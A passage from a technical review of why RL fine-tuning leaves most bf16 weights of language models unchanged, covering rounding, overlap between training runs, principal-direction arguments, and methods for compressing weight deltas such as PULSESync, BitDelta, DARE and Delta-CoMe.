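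Zhu and colleagues instead kept bf16 and raised the learning rate so that more steps would survive rounding. The sparsity again largely disappeared. This is weaker evidence about rounding, because a higher learning rate changes the training itself and could lead to a different model, whereas a more precise format mainly reveals changes that bf16 would have hidden.

A high count of changed 32-bit weights doesn't show that the "true" update is dense, because almost any nonzero gradient will change a 32-bit weight, even if the gradient is pure noise. Near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit values are only about 0.000000002 apart, so a single step of 0.000003 moves a weight past more than a thousand of them. The count is as uninformative as the exact rank of a delta.

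### How single steps add up

Single steps leave about 99% of the weights unchanged, while whole training runs leave between 36% and 96% unchanged. The single-step figure doesn't determine the whole-run figure. Suppose all the weights in a group are near 0.02, start at random places within their rounding intervals, and move steadily in one direction by 0.000003 per step. Each weight would cross into a new interval about every 41 steps. Any single step would leave about 97.5% of the bf16 values unchanged, but after 41 steps every value would have changed. At the other extreme, the same 2.5% of the weights could change back and forth throughout training while the rest stayed the same.

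Real runs are closer to the second case, at least over short periods. In Miahi and Belilovsky's runs, more than 97% of the weights were typically the same as they had been 32 steps earlier. If each step had changed a new random 1% of the weights, fewer than 75% would have stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* found that by the tenth synchronisation, about three quarters of the weights that changed had changed before, compared with less than 8% if the weights had been chosen at random.

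Rounding would produce some of this repetition. Small weights have narrow rounding intervals, so they change often. A larger weight near the edge of its interval can cross that edge repeatedly as its gradient changes sign.

How far a weight moves over a whole run depends on how consistently its steps go in the same direction. If a weight moves at random, steps in opposite directions partly cancel, and its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The table gives a rough calculation for runs with a 32-bit master copy. The middle columns show how many steps a weight near 0.02 needs to reach the edge of its interval. The last column is calculated for a model in which every weight moves at random for 1,000 steps and the weights follow a bell curve with a median size of 0.01, as in Miahi and Belilovsky's 7-billion-weight model.

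| Learning rate | Steps needed, same direction | Steps needed, random directions | Weights unchanged after 1,000 random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 122 | about 15,000 | 77% |
| 0.000001 | 61 | about 3,700 | 59% |
| 0.000003 | 20 | about 410 | 26% |
| 0.00001 | 6 | about 37 | 8% |

No weight in this calculation is special, and every weight moves at every step, but the two lowest learning rates still give figures like those for released RL models. Mukherjee and colleagues used 0.0000005 in their masking experiments, and Zhu and colleagues used 0.000001 in their own RL runs. The highest rate gives a dense update like those from SFT, which typically uses higher learning rates than RL. Random movement would also explain why fewer additional weights change per step as training continues, since a weight moving randomly needs four times as many steps to get twice as far.

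The calculation is too simple to predict individual runs. It leaves out steady movement, which would change more weights and which real training must include for the model to improve. It also fails for the distillation runs of Piskorz and colleagues, where a learning rate of 0.00001 left 85% to 90% of the weights unchanged. Those runs may have been trained without a 32-bit master copy, which could produce a figure like that because only the smallest weights would ever change, but this is a guess.

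### Whether rounding explains which weights stay the same

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes updates look sparser, but argue that it can't fully explain the sparsity. Their training program keeps the optimiser's running averages and adds up gradients in 32-bit precision. They conclude that RL must consistently change some parts of the model more than others, and that rounding hides the weaker changes elsewhere.

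Rounding alone does not explain the sparsity. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight near 0.02 that always moved in the same direction would change its bf16 value after 61 steps. If its value is still the same after several hundred steps, those steps must have been unusually small or have largely cancelled out. Rounding can't explain why this happened to one weight and not to another of the same size.

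But random steps can also cancel, leaving a weight unchanged even if training has no bias towards particular weights. The calculation above produces sparse updates this way, even with a 32-bit master copy. So a sparse result with high-precision arithmetic isn't enough to show that RL favours particular weights.

Rounding also partly predicts which weights change. A weight of 0.001 needs to move only about a sixteenth as far as a weight of 0.02 to reach the next bf16 value, so small weights should change more often. In Zhu and colleagues' RL models, the smallest weights were indeed more likely to change than expected by chance. Two runs from the same starting model also begin with the same small weights, so their update masks should overlap somewhat even if their training data has nothing in common. Showing that RL itself favors certain weights would require a pattern that remains after accounting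 for weight size.

### Sending only the changed weights

Whatever causes them, sparse steps let the trainer send only the changed weights at each synchronisation. Otherwise it would have to send the full model, which is 14 GB for 7 billion weights.

Miahi and Belilovsky's method, PULSESync, sends a patch instead:

1. The trainer compares the new bf16 weights with the previous version and finds every weight whose bits differ.
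2. It records the position and new value of each changed weight. To save space, it stores each position as the distance from the previous changed weight.
3. It compresses the result with a standard compression program and sends it.
4. The receiving machine unpacks the patch and overwrites the weights at those positions.

The patch contains new values rather than differences because adding a difference could introduce a rounding error. Overwriting the old values gives the receiver exactly the same bits as the trainer. In the live system, each patch also includes a checksum of the complete new model, which the receiver uses to confirm that its copy is exact.

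The headline patch size of 140 MB is approximate. If 1% of the weights change, their new values alone take up that much before compression, and their positions add more. The actual size depends on the learning rate. In tests at a learning rate of 0.000003, patches made with the default compression program averaged 79 times smaller than the full model, which would be about 180 MB here. In live training over the public internet at 0.000001, patches averaged 108 MB, or about 130 times smaller than the full model, even though the trainer could take up to eight steps between uploads. The lower learning rate probably accounts for much of the reduction, though at least one other Adam setting also differed.

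*SparseRL-Sync* uses the same idea for models with up to 671 billion weights. Its compressed patches are about 60 to 101 times smaller than a full bf16 copy.

These patches work so well because the receiver already has the version from the previous synchronisation. A receiver with only the original model would need every change from the run, and those changes affect far more than 1% of the weights.

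### What an absorbed change does

An absorbed change affects neither the model's next answer nor the next gradients, because both are computed from the bf16 weights, which stay the same. Any improvement in the answers during such a run must therefore come from changes that survived rounding.

With a master copy, though, a change too small to alter the bf16 value still affects later training. It moves the master weight closer to or further from a rounding boundary, which helps determine when the bf16 value will next change. Hundreds of these small changes can contribute to a single change in the bf16 value.

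Miahi and Belilovsky's second method, PULSELoCo, depends on keeping these small changes. Four trainers work separately for a few steps and then combine their updates. Each trainer sends only the changes large enough to alter a bf16 weight, on average 3.6% to 5.2% of them, and saves the rest to add to its next update. By the end of training, the models did about as well as when the trainers sent every change. They sometimes improved more slowly at first, which Miahi and Belilovsky attribute to small changes that hadn't yet built up enough to be sent. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the trainers discarded the small changes.

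If the developer releases only the bf16 weights, any changes that exist only in the master copy are lost, and the sparse delta is the entire difference between the released model and the starting model. Most weights in many released RL models are identical to the original ones, but this doesn't show that training never updated them, or that they would have stayed the same with a higher learning rate, a longer run or a more precise number format.

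## Which weights change, and why

Rounding makes small weights more likely to change than large ones, but Mukherjee et al. and Zhu et al. think it doesn't fully explain which weights change. Both groups found that different RL runs from the same starting model change many of the same weights, and they attribute this to the pretrained model's structure.

### Overlap between runs

Mukherjee and colleagues measure one-sided overlap, the share of the weights changed in a first run that also changed in a second. If A and B are the sets of weights changed in the first and second runs, the overlap is |A ∩ B|/|A|. If the second run had changed weights at random, the expected overlap would be the share of all weights that it changed. Each comparison gives two figures, because either run can be A.

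| What differed between the runs | Overlap | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% and 60.6% | 36.7% and 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% |

The first two rows compare DPO runs from the 8-billion-weight Tulu 3. The last row compares a DPO run with a PRIME run, both from the SFT version of Eurus-2.

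Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. They measured Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights changed in both runs divided by the number changed in at least one. In the 13th layer, the average overlap was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 by chance. These figures aren't comparable with one-sided overlap, the share of one run's changes that also appear in the other. If two runs each change 60% of the weights, a Jaccard overlap of 0.58 corresponds to a one-sided overlap of about 73%, compared with 60% by chance.

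The changes shared across runs form stripes. In the matrices that produce an attention head's queries, keys and values, the stripes are rows, some of which change in most runs and others in few. In the matrix applied to the head's output, the stripes are columns. Each stripe corresponds to one coordinate inside the head. Within a single run, the same rows stood out at steps 240, 720 and 1,200, while the total number of changed weights grew. Zhu and colleagues also saw stripes in Llama and Mistral models.

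### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues explain this pattern with three "gates" that an update passes through: a KL anchor, the model's geometry and the precision of the stored weights.

The KL anchor is the claim that each on-policy step changes the model's outputs only a little. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Zhu and colleagues compare a training step with an ideal update that multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. They prove that the real step moves the outputs no further than the ideal one, apart from a vanishing error. The proof assumes that the step is small and fits the ideal as closely as the model can. When there is no KL penalty, they rely on clipping, which is meant to keep the ratio of new to old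 probabilities between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If the ratio stays in that range, the divergence is of order ε² for small steps.

They then turn this into a limit on the weights:

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the size of the step, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, and μ is the lowest curvature among the directions the step uses. Curvature is how quickly the outputs change as the weights move in a direction. The limit is only useful if μ isn't tiny. With K = 0.0002 and μ = 1, the step can't be longer than 0.02, but with μ = 0.0001 it can be as long as 2. A model with billions of weights probably has many directions that barely affect its outputs, so the limit depends heavily on the assumption about μ. The limit also applies to only one step at a time, and in one of the paper's runs without a KL penalty, the divergence from the starting model rose steadily.

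The model's geometry is supposed to determine where the step goes. Zhu and colleagues argue that a pretrained matrix steers small steps away from its principal directions, the singular directions with the largest singular values, and towards directions of low curvature. They give two bounds for a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … and an update ΔW:

- The space spanned by the top k directions rotates by an angle θ with sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂/(σₖ − σₖ₊₁).
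- No singular value changes by more than ‖ΔW‖₂.

‖ΔW‖₂ is the spectral norm of the update. The first bound requires a gap between σₖ and σₖ₊₁. Both bounds come from standard matrix theory and hold for any update of the same norm, including a random one or one from SFT. They guarantee that a small update can't disturb the matrix much, but they don't imply that RL updates favor particular directions, so evidence for steering has to come from experiments.

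Finally, limited precision hides the smallest changes through absorption, so a preference for changing certain weights looks like sparsity. *SparseRL-Sync* uses this whole explanation for its own measurements.

### Rotation and spectral drift

Zhu and colleagues compared the principal directions and singular values of several models before and after training. RL barely changed either, while SFT changed both much more. This was also true of two Qwen3-14B models with similar mathematics scores, one trained with SFT and the other with RL.

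Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests on Qwen3-8B in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*. In a representative layer, the principal directions rotated by more than 10° under SFT, about 1° under on-policy distillation and less than 0.5° under RLVR. Spectral drift, the change in the list of singular values relative to its original size, was around 10⁻³ for SFT, 10⁻⁴ for on-policy distillation and 10⁻⁵ for RLVR.

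The size of the updates could explain much of this. SFT ran for about 5,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00001, whereas RLVR ran for about 1,000 steps at 0.000001. Cai and colleagues found SFT deltas 10 to 100 times larger than RL deltas, and the bounds above allow proportionally more rotation and drift for a larger delta. A test of steering would need to compare RL with random updates of the same norm.

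Zhu and colleagues also found little rotation in models trained as agents and in models trained with DPO and SimPO on fixed preference pairs. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the model generating new answers at every step.

### Principal weights and small weights

Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each pretrained matrix from only its top k singular directions to see which individual weights RL avoids. They call the weights with the largest values in this rebuilt matrix "principal weights" and use them as a stand-in for high-curvature directions, which take too much compute to find for long answers. Compared with chance, RL changed fewer of the principal weights and more of the smallest weights.

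These two results may have the same cause. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding alone would make them change less often. Zhu and colleagues also removed the small weights from the set of principal weights, and found that its overlap with the changed weights fell further. But this leaves only the larger principal weights, which rounding affects most, and a smaller set would overlap less by chance. Comparing principal and non-principal weights of the same size would be more informative.

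Shen and colleagues report that 73.5% of the weights changed by RLVR were among the smallest 30%. This means that training changed about 68% of the smallest weights and 11% of the others.

The earlier rough calculation with randomly moving weights can also estimate the figure expected from rounding alone. This time, the median weight size is between 0.010 and 0.014. The typical distance moved is the same for large and small weights, and is set to match the total share of changed weights.

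| Training | Weights changed | Share of changes among the smallest 30% | Expected from rounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.7% | 31.9% | 32% |
| On-policy distillation | 46.3% | 53.6% | 54–55% |
| RLVR | 27.8% | 73.5% | 73–76% |

The agreement is close, even though the calculation distinguishes weights only by size. RLVR's concentration of updates on small weights is therefore weak evidence of steering.

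### How much overlap weight size explains

Runs also overlap because they start with the same small weights, and this effect is strongest when training keeps no 32-bit master copy. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) calculates that a step of 0.00001 can't change any bf16 weight larger than about 0.004. In part of a robot-control model, 88% of the weights were larger than that. If no step exceeded 0.00001, two unrelated training runs could change only the same 12% of weights.

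With a master copy, larger weights can change too, but less often than smaller ones. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated their baseline as if every weight were equally likely to change, and so did Zhu and colleagues. The next table shows the same rough calculation for two runs whose weights move completely independently, using each group's own test for a changed weight. Where the runs changed different numbers of weights, the table gives the overlap as a share of the smaller set.

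| Comparison | Chance | Expected from weight size | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 36.7% | 58–60% | 60.5% |
| Different data | 36.7% | 70–74% | 67.1% |
| Different seed, data and algorithm | 23.0% | 55–60% | 59.1% |
| Five RL models (Jaccard) | 0.43 | 0.55–0.56 | 0.58 |

So weight size could account for most or all of the extra overlap. The calculation is crude, since real weights don't follow one bell curve and training isn't random. It also doesn't rule out steering, because a genuine preference for weights that happen to be small would give similar figures. Still, overlap above the usual baseline isn't good evidence that RL selects particular weights. Better evidence would be overlap among weights of similar size, or stripes that don't match the rows and columns with the smallest weights.

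### Rotating the weights

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the pretrained geometry causes the overlap. Before training Qwen3-4B-Base, they changed the weights of two layers without changing what the model computes. In each attention head, one matrix produces a list of values and another takes that list as input. They multiplied the first matrix by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates the values, and adjusted the second to undo the rotation. In one of the two layers, they also reordered the heads.

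They then compared which weights changed in this run and in an ordinary one. The overlap fell to chance level in the altered layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the pretrained geometry causes the bias.

However, a rotation also changes which weights are small. For example, rotating two weights of 0.001 and 0.02 by 45° gives about 0.015 and 0.013, so the small weight that rounding would have allowed to change easily is gone. The explanation based on weight size therefore also predicts that the overlap will disappear. Reordering the heads doesn't settle the question either, because it moves the small weights along with all the others. The experiment does show that the overlap depends on how the pretrained weights are laid out, rather than on fixed positions in the matrix.

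### Training only some of the weights

Zhu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different sets of weights frozen. They chose the sets based on the starting model, so unlike Mukherjee and colleagues, they didn't need a full training run first. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
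|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only principal weights gave the worst results and moved the model's outputs away from those of the starting model most slowly. This fits the three-gate account, but also the explanation based on weight size. The experiment also didn't include a random set of half the weights to compare with the principal set.

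The set of small weights is the closest thing to a control for weight size. It did better than the non-principal set and, after 320 steps, better than the larger set that combined the two. Being small may therefore matter more than being non-principal, though the differences are only one or two points. Separating the two properties would require training principal and non-principal weights of matching sizes, or repeating the experiment with weights stored in 32 bits.

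### Principal directions under direct tests

Some experiments test the role of principal directions without counting changed weights. PiSSA is a version of LoRA that starts its thin matrices from the principal directions of the base weights. Zhu and colleagues found that it did no better than ordinary LoRA in RL and often collapsed at higher learning rates. Both of PiSSA's thin matrices start with substantial values, while one of LoRA's normally starts at zero, so the same learning rate can change the model more under PiSSA, which may have contributed to the collapse.

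In *GCPO*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that movement along principal directions can do harm. They took one GRPO update from training Qwen3-8B on tool use and varied the part that overlapped with the principal directions, keeping the update's norm fixed. Removing that part raised accuracy above the original 56.9%, and strengthening it lowered accuracy. Adding a similar amount along random directions did much less damage. Models trained with updates confined to the space outside the top eight principal directions scored 1.0 to 2.4 points higher than the best competing method on mathematics, code and tool use.

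They also report that, on average, 93.8% of the energy of each update to Qwen3-8B lay outside the principal directions, and 97.7% for GLM4-9B. A random update would also lie mostly outside these directions, so the figures alone don't show that RL avoids them. For a random update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the expected share outside is 99.6% with eight principal directions on each side, and 93.8% with 128. If eight were used, an average of 93.8% would mean that RL used the principal directions more than a random update would.

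The TinyLoRA results show that RL can also succeed when it changes each matrix only along its top two singular directions. Principal directions may be so sensitive that a small change along them is enough to improve the model, or to damage it if the change is poorly chosen.

Direct measurements of curvature are a more serious problem for the claim that RL moves in low-curvature directions. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how much updates to released models changed the models' outputs, using KL divergence for very small movements, and divided each change by the average for random updates of the same size. This ratio, which he calls leverage, was about 5 for SFT and between 388 and 1,508 for RL with verifiable rewards, so the RL updates lie in directions with hundreds of times the average curvature of random ones.

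The comparison with SFT is less clear, because leverage falls as an SFT update grows, and the SFT updates were about a hundred times larger. At equal sizes, the released RL updates had 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of an SFT run on a 7-billion-weight model. RL could still avoid the very steepest directions while using others far steeper than average, but "low-curvature" would then be the wrong description.

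Shiromani also found that rounding can create a misleading geometric pattern. When he trained a small Qwen model in bf16 without a 32-bit master copy of the weights, the largest changes fell disproportionately on high-curvature weights. The pattern was absent when he kept the master copy.

### Small changes in the outputs

*RL's Razor* offers an explanation based on outputs instead of weights. According to Wei and colleagues' summary, on-policy RL is biased towards solutions with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

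For example, suppose a model solves a problem by method A 20% of the time and by method B 5% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Many different policies would solve it every time. One that used only B would have a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3.0, from the original model. The smallest possible divergence is ln 4, or about 1.4, for a policy that uses A 80% of the time and B 20%, which keeps the original four-to-one ratio. RL tends towards this kind of solution because it reweights answers the model already gives. SFT might instead teach method C, which the model never used.

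The changes in the model's outputs may also be concentrated. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the gains from RLVR to large changes at a minority of tokens, mostly ones the model had given low probability.

A preference for small changes in the outputs can't explain which weights change, because it doesn't depend on principal directions or number formats and could hold even if every weight changed. Zhu and colleagues rotated layers of a model without changing its outputs, so the same solution was closest to both the original and the rotated model before training. RL still changed different weights in the rotated layers.

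## Compressing an update after training

Delta compression reduces the storage needed for many versions of one model. It keeps a single copy of the base model and stores each version's weight delta in fewer bits. Exact compression rebuilds every bit of the tuned model. Lossy compression saves more space but produces a slightly different model, which has to be tested again.

### Counting the bits of an exact copy

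If training changes a fraction p of the weights, at random positions, then recording the positions takes −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per weight of the model, and storing the new 16-bit values takes another 16p bits per weight.

| Weights changed | Positions (bits) | New values (bits) | Total (bits) | Times smaller than 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 66 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.80 | 1.09 | 15 |
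| 20% | 0.72 | 3.20 | 3.92 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 8.00 | 9.00 | 1.8 |
| 97.2% | 0.18 | 15.55 | 15.74 | 1.02 |

The 1% row describes a single step of RL, and its estimate is close to the factor of 79 that Miahi and Belilovsky measured for PULSESync's patches. The 20% row is typical of a whole RL or preference-training run. The last row describes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained by SFT on a stronger model's answers. Wu and colleagues found that only 2.8% of its bf16 weights were unchanged, so leaving those out saves almost nothing.

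The estimates overstate the bits needed to send the new values, because the receiver already has the old ones and the new ones are usually close to them. If every changed weight had moved to a neighbouring bf16 value, one bit per changed weight would record whether it went up or down. The 20% case would then need only 0.92 bits per weight, a lossless 17-fold saving.

### One bit per weight

Most work on compressing whole fine-tuning runs is lossy. The usual starting point is a method by Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, which treats each weight matrix as follows:

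1. Subtract the base matrix from the tuned one.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, as one bit.
3. Multiply all the signs by a single scale, α, which starts as the average absolute value of the entries.
4. Tune the scales by distillation. The original and compressed models process the same text, and training adjusts only the scales until the two models' raw scores for the next token match as closely as possible.

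The last step needs just 800 short passages of ordinary web text, and takes about ten minutes for a 70-billion-weight model.

If a delta has the entries 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, their average absolute value is 0.2, so the compressed delta is 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. The first two entries are each off by 0.1, for a total squared error of 0.02. The squared size of the original delta was 0.18, so compression has lost 11% of it.

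In general, the lost share is 1 − (mean of |Δ|)²/(mean of Δ²). It is zero if all the changes have the same absolute size, and grows as their sizes become more uneven. For normally distributed changes it is 1 − 2/π, or about 36%. Tuning the scales brings the model's outputs closer to the original's, but it can't reduce this loss, because the mean of |Δ| is already the scale that minimizes it.

Despite the loss, most scores don't fall much. Each cell in the table gives the fine-tuned model's score, then its score after compression. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade conversations out of 10. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of human preferences.

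| Model | Training | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B Chat | SFT and RLHF | 45.3 → 45.0 | 22.7 → 20.2 | 6.56 → 6.47 |
| Llama 2-70B Chat | SFT and RLHF | 52.8 → 51.4 | 47.6 → 48.8 | 7.12 → 7.06 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | SFT | 55.9 → 55.2 | 32.8 → 31.5 | 6.86 → 6.43 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | SFT and DPO | 55.1 → 58.4 | 34.3 → 31.9 | 7.18 → 7.00 |

Tuning the scales matters. Without it, Llama 2-70B Chat scored only 41.6 on TruthfulQA, less than the 44.8 of its base model.

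GSM8K is a poor test of compression for three of these models. Fine-tuning had made them worse at it, so a compressed version could score well just by behaving more like the base model. Fine-tuning did improve Llama 2-7B Chat, and its compressed version kept 73% of the improvement on GSM8K and 94% on TruthfulQA. The Vicuna-13B results are unreliable because six of the figures are identical to those of other models in the same table, probably through a copying error.

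BitDelta shrinks the delta for Llama 2-7B from 13.48 GB to 1.24 GB, and the delta for Llama 2-70B from 137.95 GB to 8.95 GB. The deltas shrink by factors of about 11 and 15 rather than 16 because BitDelta leaves the input embeddings and the output layer uncompressed.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues also tried storing the largest singular directions of the delta. One bit per weight is enough to store 128 directions of a 4,096×4,096 matrix in 16-bit numbers. With that much storage, Llama 2-7B Chat scored 17.8 on GSM8K before any tuning of the stored numbers. After tuning it scored 11.8, which is below the base model's 13.6. A delta made by full fine-tuning evidently spreads useful changes over more than 128 directions.

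### Why large errors can do little harm

Each output of a weight matrix is a sum of thousands of terms, one for each input. The delta adds its own sum, x₁Δw₁ + x₂Δw₂ + …, where the x's are the inputs. If compression makes some terms too large and others too small, the errors partly cancel.

*DeltaDQ* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared these terms with those of the complete fine-tuned weights. The delta's terms had a much smaller variance and a narrower range. No single term dominates, so losing any one of them does little damage.

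For example, suppose a sum has 4,096 equal terms. If we drop 90% of them at random and multiply the rest by ten, the total is still right on average, with a typical error of about 5%. But if one term supplied half the total, we would have a 90% chance of dropping that term.

Canceling errors helps only if the useful terms add up. If the positive and negative terms in the original sum nearly cancel, the error can be larger than the sum. The method therefore relies on training having produced many small changes whose effects add up on the inputs the model receives in practice.

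Compression also relies on the errors being small compared with the base weights. Altaf's noise experiment showed that noise as large as a real update can make a model perform worse.

### Dropping changes at random

DARE, a method originally designed for merging models, sets each weight change to zero with probability s and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − s). Jiang and colleagues tested it on WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model that scores 55.5% on GSM8K, and compared it with keeping only the largest changes.

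| Share of changes kept | DARE | Largest changes only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 1 in 8 | 50.1% | 32.4% |
| 1 in 16 | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| 1 in 32 | 46.1% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 64 | 29.9% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 128 | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Surprisingly, keeping random changes works better than keeping the largest ones. Keeping only the largest changes without rescaling them removes many small contributions to the sum, whereas DARE rescales the changes it keeps, which preserves the sum on average. Larger models still performed well with more of their changes dropped. With one change in 16 left, WizardMath-70B scored 81.1%, compared with 81.8% before compression.

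DARE eventually fails because its random error grows as more changes are dropped. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) gives the variance of the error in one term as γ²a²s/(1 − s), where a is the term's original value, s is the fraction of changes dropped, and γ is an extra scaling factor. DARE uses γ = 1, so the variance is 9a² when 90% of the changes are dropped and 99a² when 99% are. A smaller γ reduces this random error but makes the whole delta too small on average.

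The paper's method, UltraDelta, uses a γ between 0.5 and 1, with smaller values for deltas whose singular values have a larger sum. It also rounds each change to one of 16 levels (4 bits) and drops fewer changes in layers where they vary more. The tests used Llama models fine-tuned for mathematics, code or chat. At a stated 80-fold reduction, the 7-billion-weight models averaged 45.6, compared with 45.4 before compression. At 133-fold, the 13-billion-weight models averaged 52.1, compared with 50.9. Each average covers only one benchmark per model, so these small gains may be noise.

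Such ratios also leave out part of the required storage. UltraDelta's factor of 80 comes from keeping 5% of the changes at 4 bits each, or 0.2 bits per weight. Storing the positions of those changes takes about 0.29 more bits per weight, which lowers the reduction to about 33-fold. Someone who stores the random seed can regenerate the positions instead, but then the seed and the procedure are part of the description.

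DeltaDQ, from Jiang and colleagues, is an even clearer case. It drops some of the changes in each small group within a row, rounds the rest to 4 bits, then sorts them by value into separate matrices. WizardMath-7B scores exactly 52.69% at stated reductions of 32, 64 and 128 times because all three versions contain the same numbers. The sorting only moves information from the values to the positions, and the stated ratio doesn't count the positions. With one change in eight kept, the positions and values need about 1.04 bits per weight, a 15-fold reduction, or 32-fold if a seed can regenerate the positions.

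### Giving some parts more bits

BitDelta uses the same number of bits for every weight in the matrices it compresses. *Delta-CoMe* (Ping, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead varies the precision across singular directions. It stores the two strongest directions with 8-bit numbers, the next 32 with 3-bit numbers, and as many others as fit within the storage limit with 2-bit numbers. At a limit of one bit per weight, this stores about 1,000 directions of a 4,096×4,096 matrix, compared with 128 if every direction used 16-bit numbers.

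The methods were compared at this size. WizardMath's published recipe includes an RL stage, and Llama 2-7B Chat was trained with SFT and RLHF. MagicoderS-CL-7B is a code model trained on example answers. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Model and test | Base | Fine-tuned | Low-rank | BitDelta | Delta-CoMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath-7B, GSM8K | 11.0 | 55.2 | 43.2 | 45.6 | 53.6 |
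| MagicoderS-CL-7B, HumanEval | 38.4 | 70.7 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2-7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 38.9 | 44.6 | 42.5 | 41.1 | 47.0 |

BitDelta kept 59% of the improvement on HumanEval, and Delta-CoMe kept 89%. Ping and colleagues chose Delta-CoMe's bit widths by GSM8K score, so its GSM8K result is slightly optimistic, but it also did better on the other tests. In the middle layers of WizardMath, its mean squared error at the output of one type of attention matrix was about a ninth of either rival method's.

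Compression saves a lot of memory when one machine serves many models. An 80 GB GPU can't hold eight separate fine-tuned copies of Llama 2-7B, but it can hold one base model and 50 deltas compressed with Delta-CoMe.

Ping and colleagues also compared compressing a full update with training a small one from the start. On mathematics and code, full training averaged 43.0 without compression and 41.9 after Delta-CoMe, while a rank-128 LoRA of the same size as the compressed update averaged 29.8. They report only one learning rate for LoRA, so more tuning might have raised its score. Still, the result fits Thinking Machines' finding that small adapters fall behind in long supervised runs.

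In *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) borrow from image compression. They cut each delta matrix into square patches, such as 16×16, and apply the cosine transform, which rewrites a patch as a mixture of smooth and rapidly varying patterns. They give 2 bits per number to the half of the patches with the largest norms and none to the rest, where every entry becomes the patch's average. The method requires no training data.

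Huang and colleagues tested four fine-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion weights, including the SFT versions of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2. The models' average score on eight tests was 57.4 before compression and 57.6 to 57.7 afterwards, compared with 47.2 for the base models. BitDelta averaged 57.1 and Delta-CoMe 54.9, but without the calibration data that both methods normally use. It's also unclear how much the cosine transform itself contributes, because there is no obvious reason for neighbouring weights to be similar, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be.

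*Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov, 2025) keeps BitDelta's signs but uses a separate scale for each row or each column, whichever better reproduces the layer's output. Suppose one row of a delta is (0.3, −0.3) and the next is (0.1, −0.1). A single scale of 0.2 gives a squared error equal to 20% of the delta's squared size, while a separate scale for each row gives no error.

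The table gives average accuracy on five short multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Fine-tuned | BitDelta | Per-axis scales | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.3% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 6.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 70.7% | 71.1% | 71.0% | 7.8 |

The extra scales take up almost no space, but all the differences are below one point. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov don't report the base models' scores, so we may learn little about the delta from these tests. The tests also don't show whether Phi-4-reasoning can still write a long chain of reasoning after compression.

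### Deltas from reinforcement learning

None of these lossy compression experiments isolates an RL stage. Llama 2 Chat was trained with RLHF, but its delta runs from the pretrained model to the final one, so it also includes the earlier SFT. The same is true of WizardMath. SFT deltas tend to be much larger than RL deltas, so we can infer little from these results about how well the RL part compresses.

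The 2026 systems that target RL directly, PULSESync and *SparseRL-Sync*, compress RL updates losslessly. *SparseRL-Sync* assumes that a training system can rely on bf16 changes being sparse.

Cai and colleagues came closest to testing lossy compression when they reduced RL deltas to their leading singular direction and kept nearly all the accuracy. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix, storing that direction takes as many numbers as a rank-1 LoRA, which is 2,048 times fewer than the full matrix. RELEX's single direction doesn't save space this way because it is as large as the matrix itself. TinyLoRA's 26 bytes describe an update that training had already restricted, rather than one compressed afterward.

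BitDelta may be a poor choice for sparse deltas because its signs can only be +1 or −1, so it moves even the unchanged weights. Suppose 20% of a matrix's weights change, all by the same amount. The best single scale is then a fifth of that amount, and compression loses 80% of the delta's squared size. BitDelta also codes zero as −1, so it moves all the unchanged weights in the same direction, and their errors may cancel less well. A lossless code could need fewer bits than BitDelta, as in the example where each changed weight moves to a neighbouring bf16 value.

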